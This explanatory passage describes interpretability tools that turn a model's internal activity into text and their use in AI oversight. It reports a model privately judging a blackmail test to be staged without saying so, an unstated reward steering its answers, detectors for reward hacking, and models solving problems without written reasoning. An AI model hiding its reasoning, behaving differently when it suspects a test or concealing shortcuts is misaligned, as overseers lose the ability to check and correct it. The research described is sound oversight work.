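These descriptions can reveal what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the description of its internal activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can check directly whether the model believed this, but the researchers found that such descriptions appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they rewrote the tests to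 be more realistic.

The tool that writes the descriptions is itself a language model, and it can be fluent and wrong too. Training rewards it when the second copy can rebuild the numbers, whether or not its statements are true. It made false claims about the text the model was reading at a substantial rate, and more training did not reduce that rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred from one word to the next were more often true. But the researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, which they could check, and not for claims about the model's reasons.

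Researchers can test a description of this kind causally, which they can't do with an answer in conversation. When Opus 4.6 gave even numbers after seeing the line of code, the descriptions included the claim that even numbers would earn a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and random changes of the same kind had less effect. This is good evidence that the reward influenced its choice, although the model's answers had never mentioned this. The method is not dependable yet. It worked only about half the time in another experiment, which was meant to change the rhyme the model was planning for a poem.

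Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to get ideas and then testing those ideas in other ways. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. If they had asked the model why it replied in Russian, its answer could hardly have revealed this mistake in its training data.

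Narrower tools look for one kind of behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies shortcuts, and detectors that identify it while the model works. Such a detector could provide evidence against a model's denial that it took a shortcut, but it would not reveal an objective that nobody had thought to look for.

The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so overseers have less to read. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring of models in use on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
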